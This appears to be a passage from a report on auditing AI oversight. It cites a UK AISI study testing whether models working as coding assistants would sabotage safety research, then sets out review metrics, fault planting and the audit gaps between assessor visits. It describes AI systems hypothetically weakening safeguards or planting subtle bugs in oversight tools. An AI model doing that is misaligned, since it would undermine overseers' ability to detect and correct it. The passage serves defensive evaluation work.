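The UK's AI Security Institute is concerned that a model working as a research assistant could weaken the safeguards of future systems or put subtle bugs into the tools that oversee them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed cases. Newer models have since replaced the ones they name, and a test for sabotage wouldn't reveal an unintentional mistake in a test generator.

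Assessors need data from inside the company to judge whether routine review is working. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time people take to respond to an alert, the number of pull requests from agents compared with the number reviewers can handle, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the permission rules. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so they recommend publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

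Assessors could also plant their own faults, which would test the checks without relying on the company's view of what matters. Assessors still couldn't replace routine review, because too much happens between visits. If the test generator from the earlier example screens 1,000 artifacts a month and its detection rate drops to 60% just after a visit, about 18 extra silent faults will get through before the assessors return three months later.
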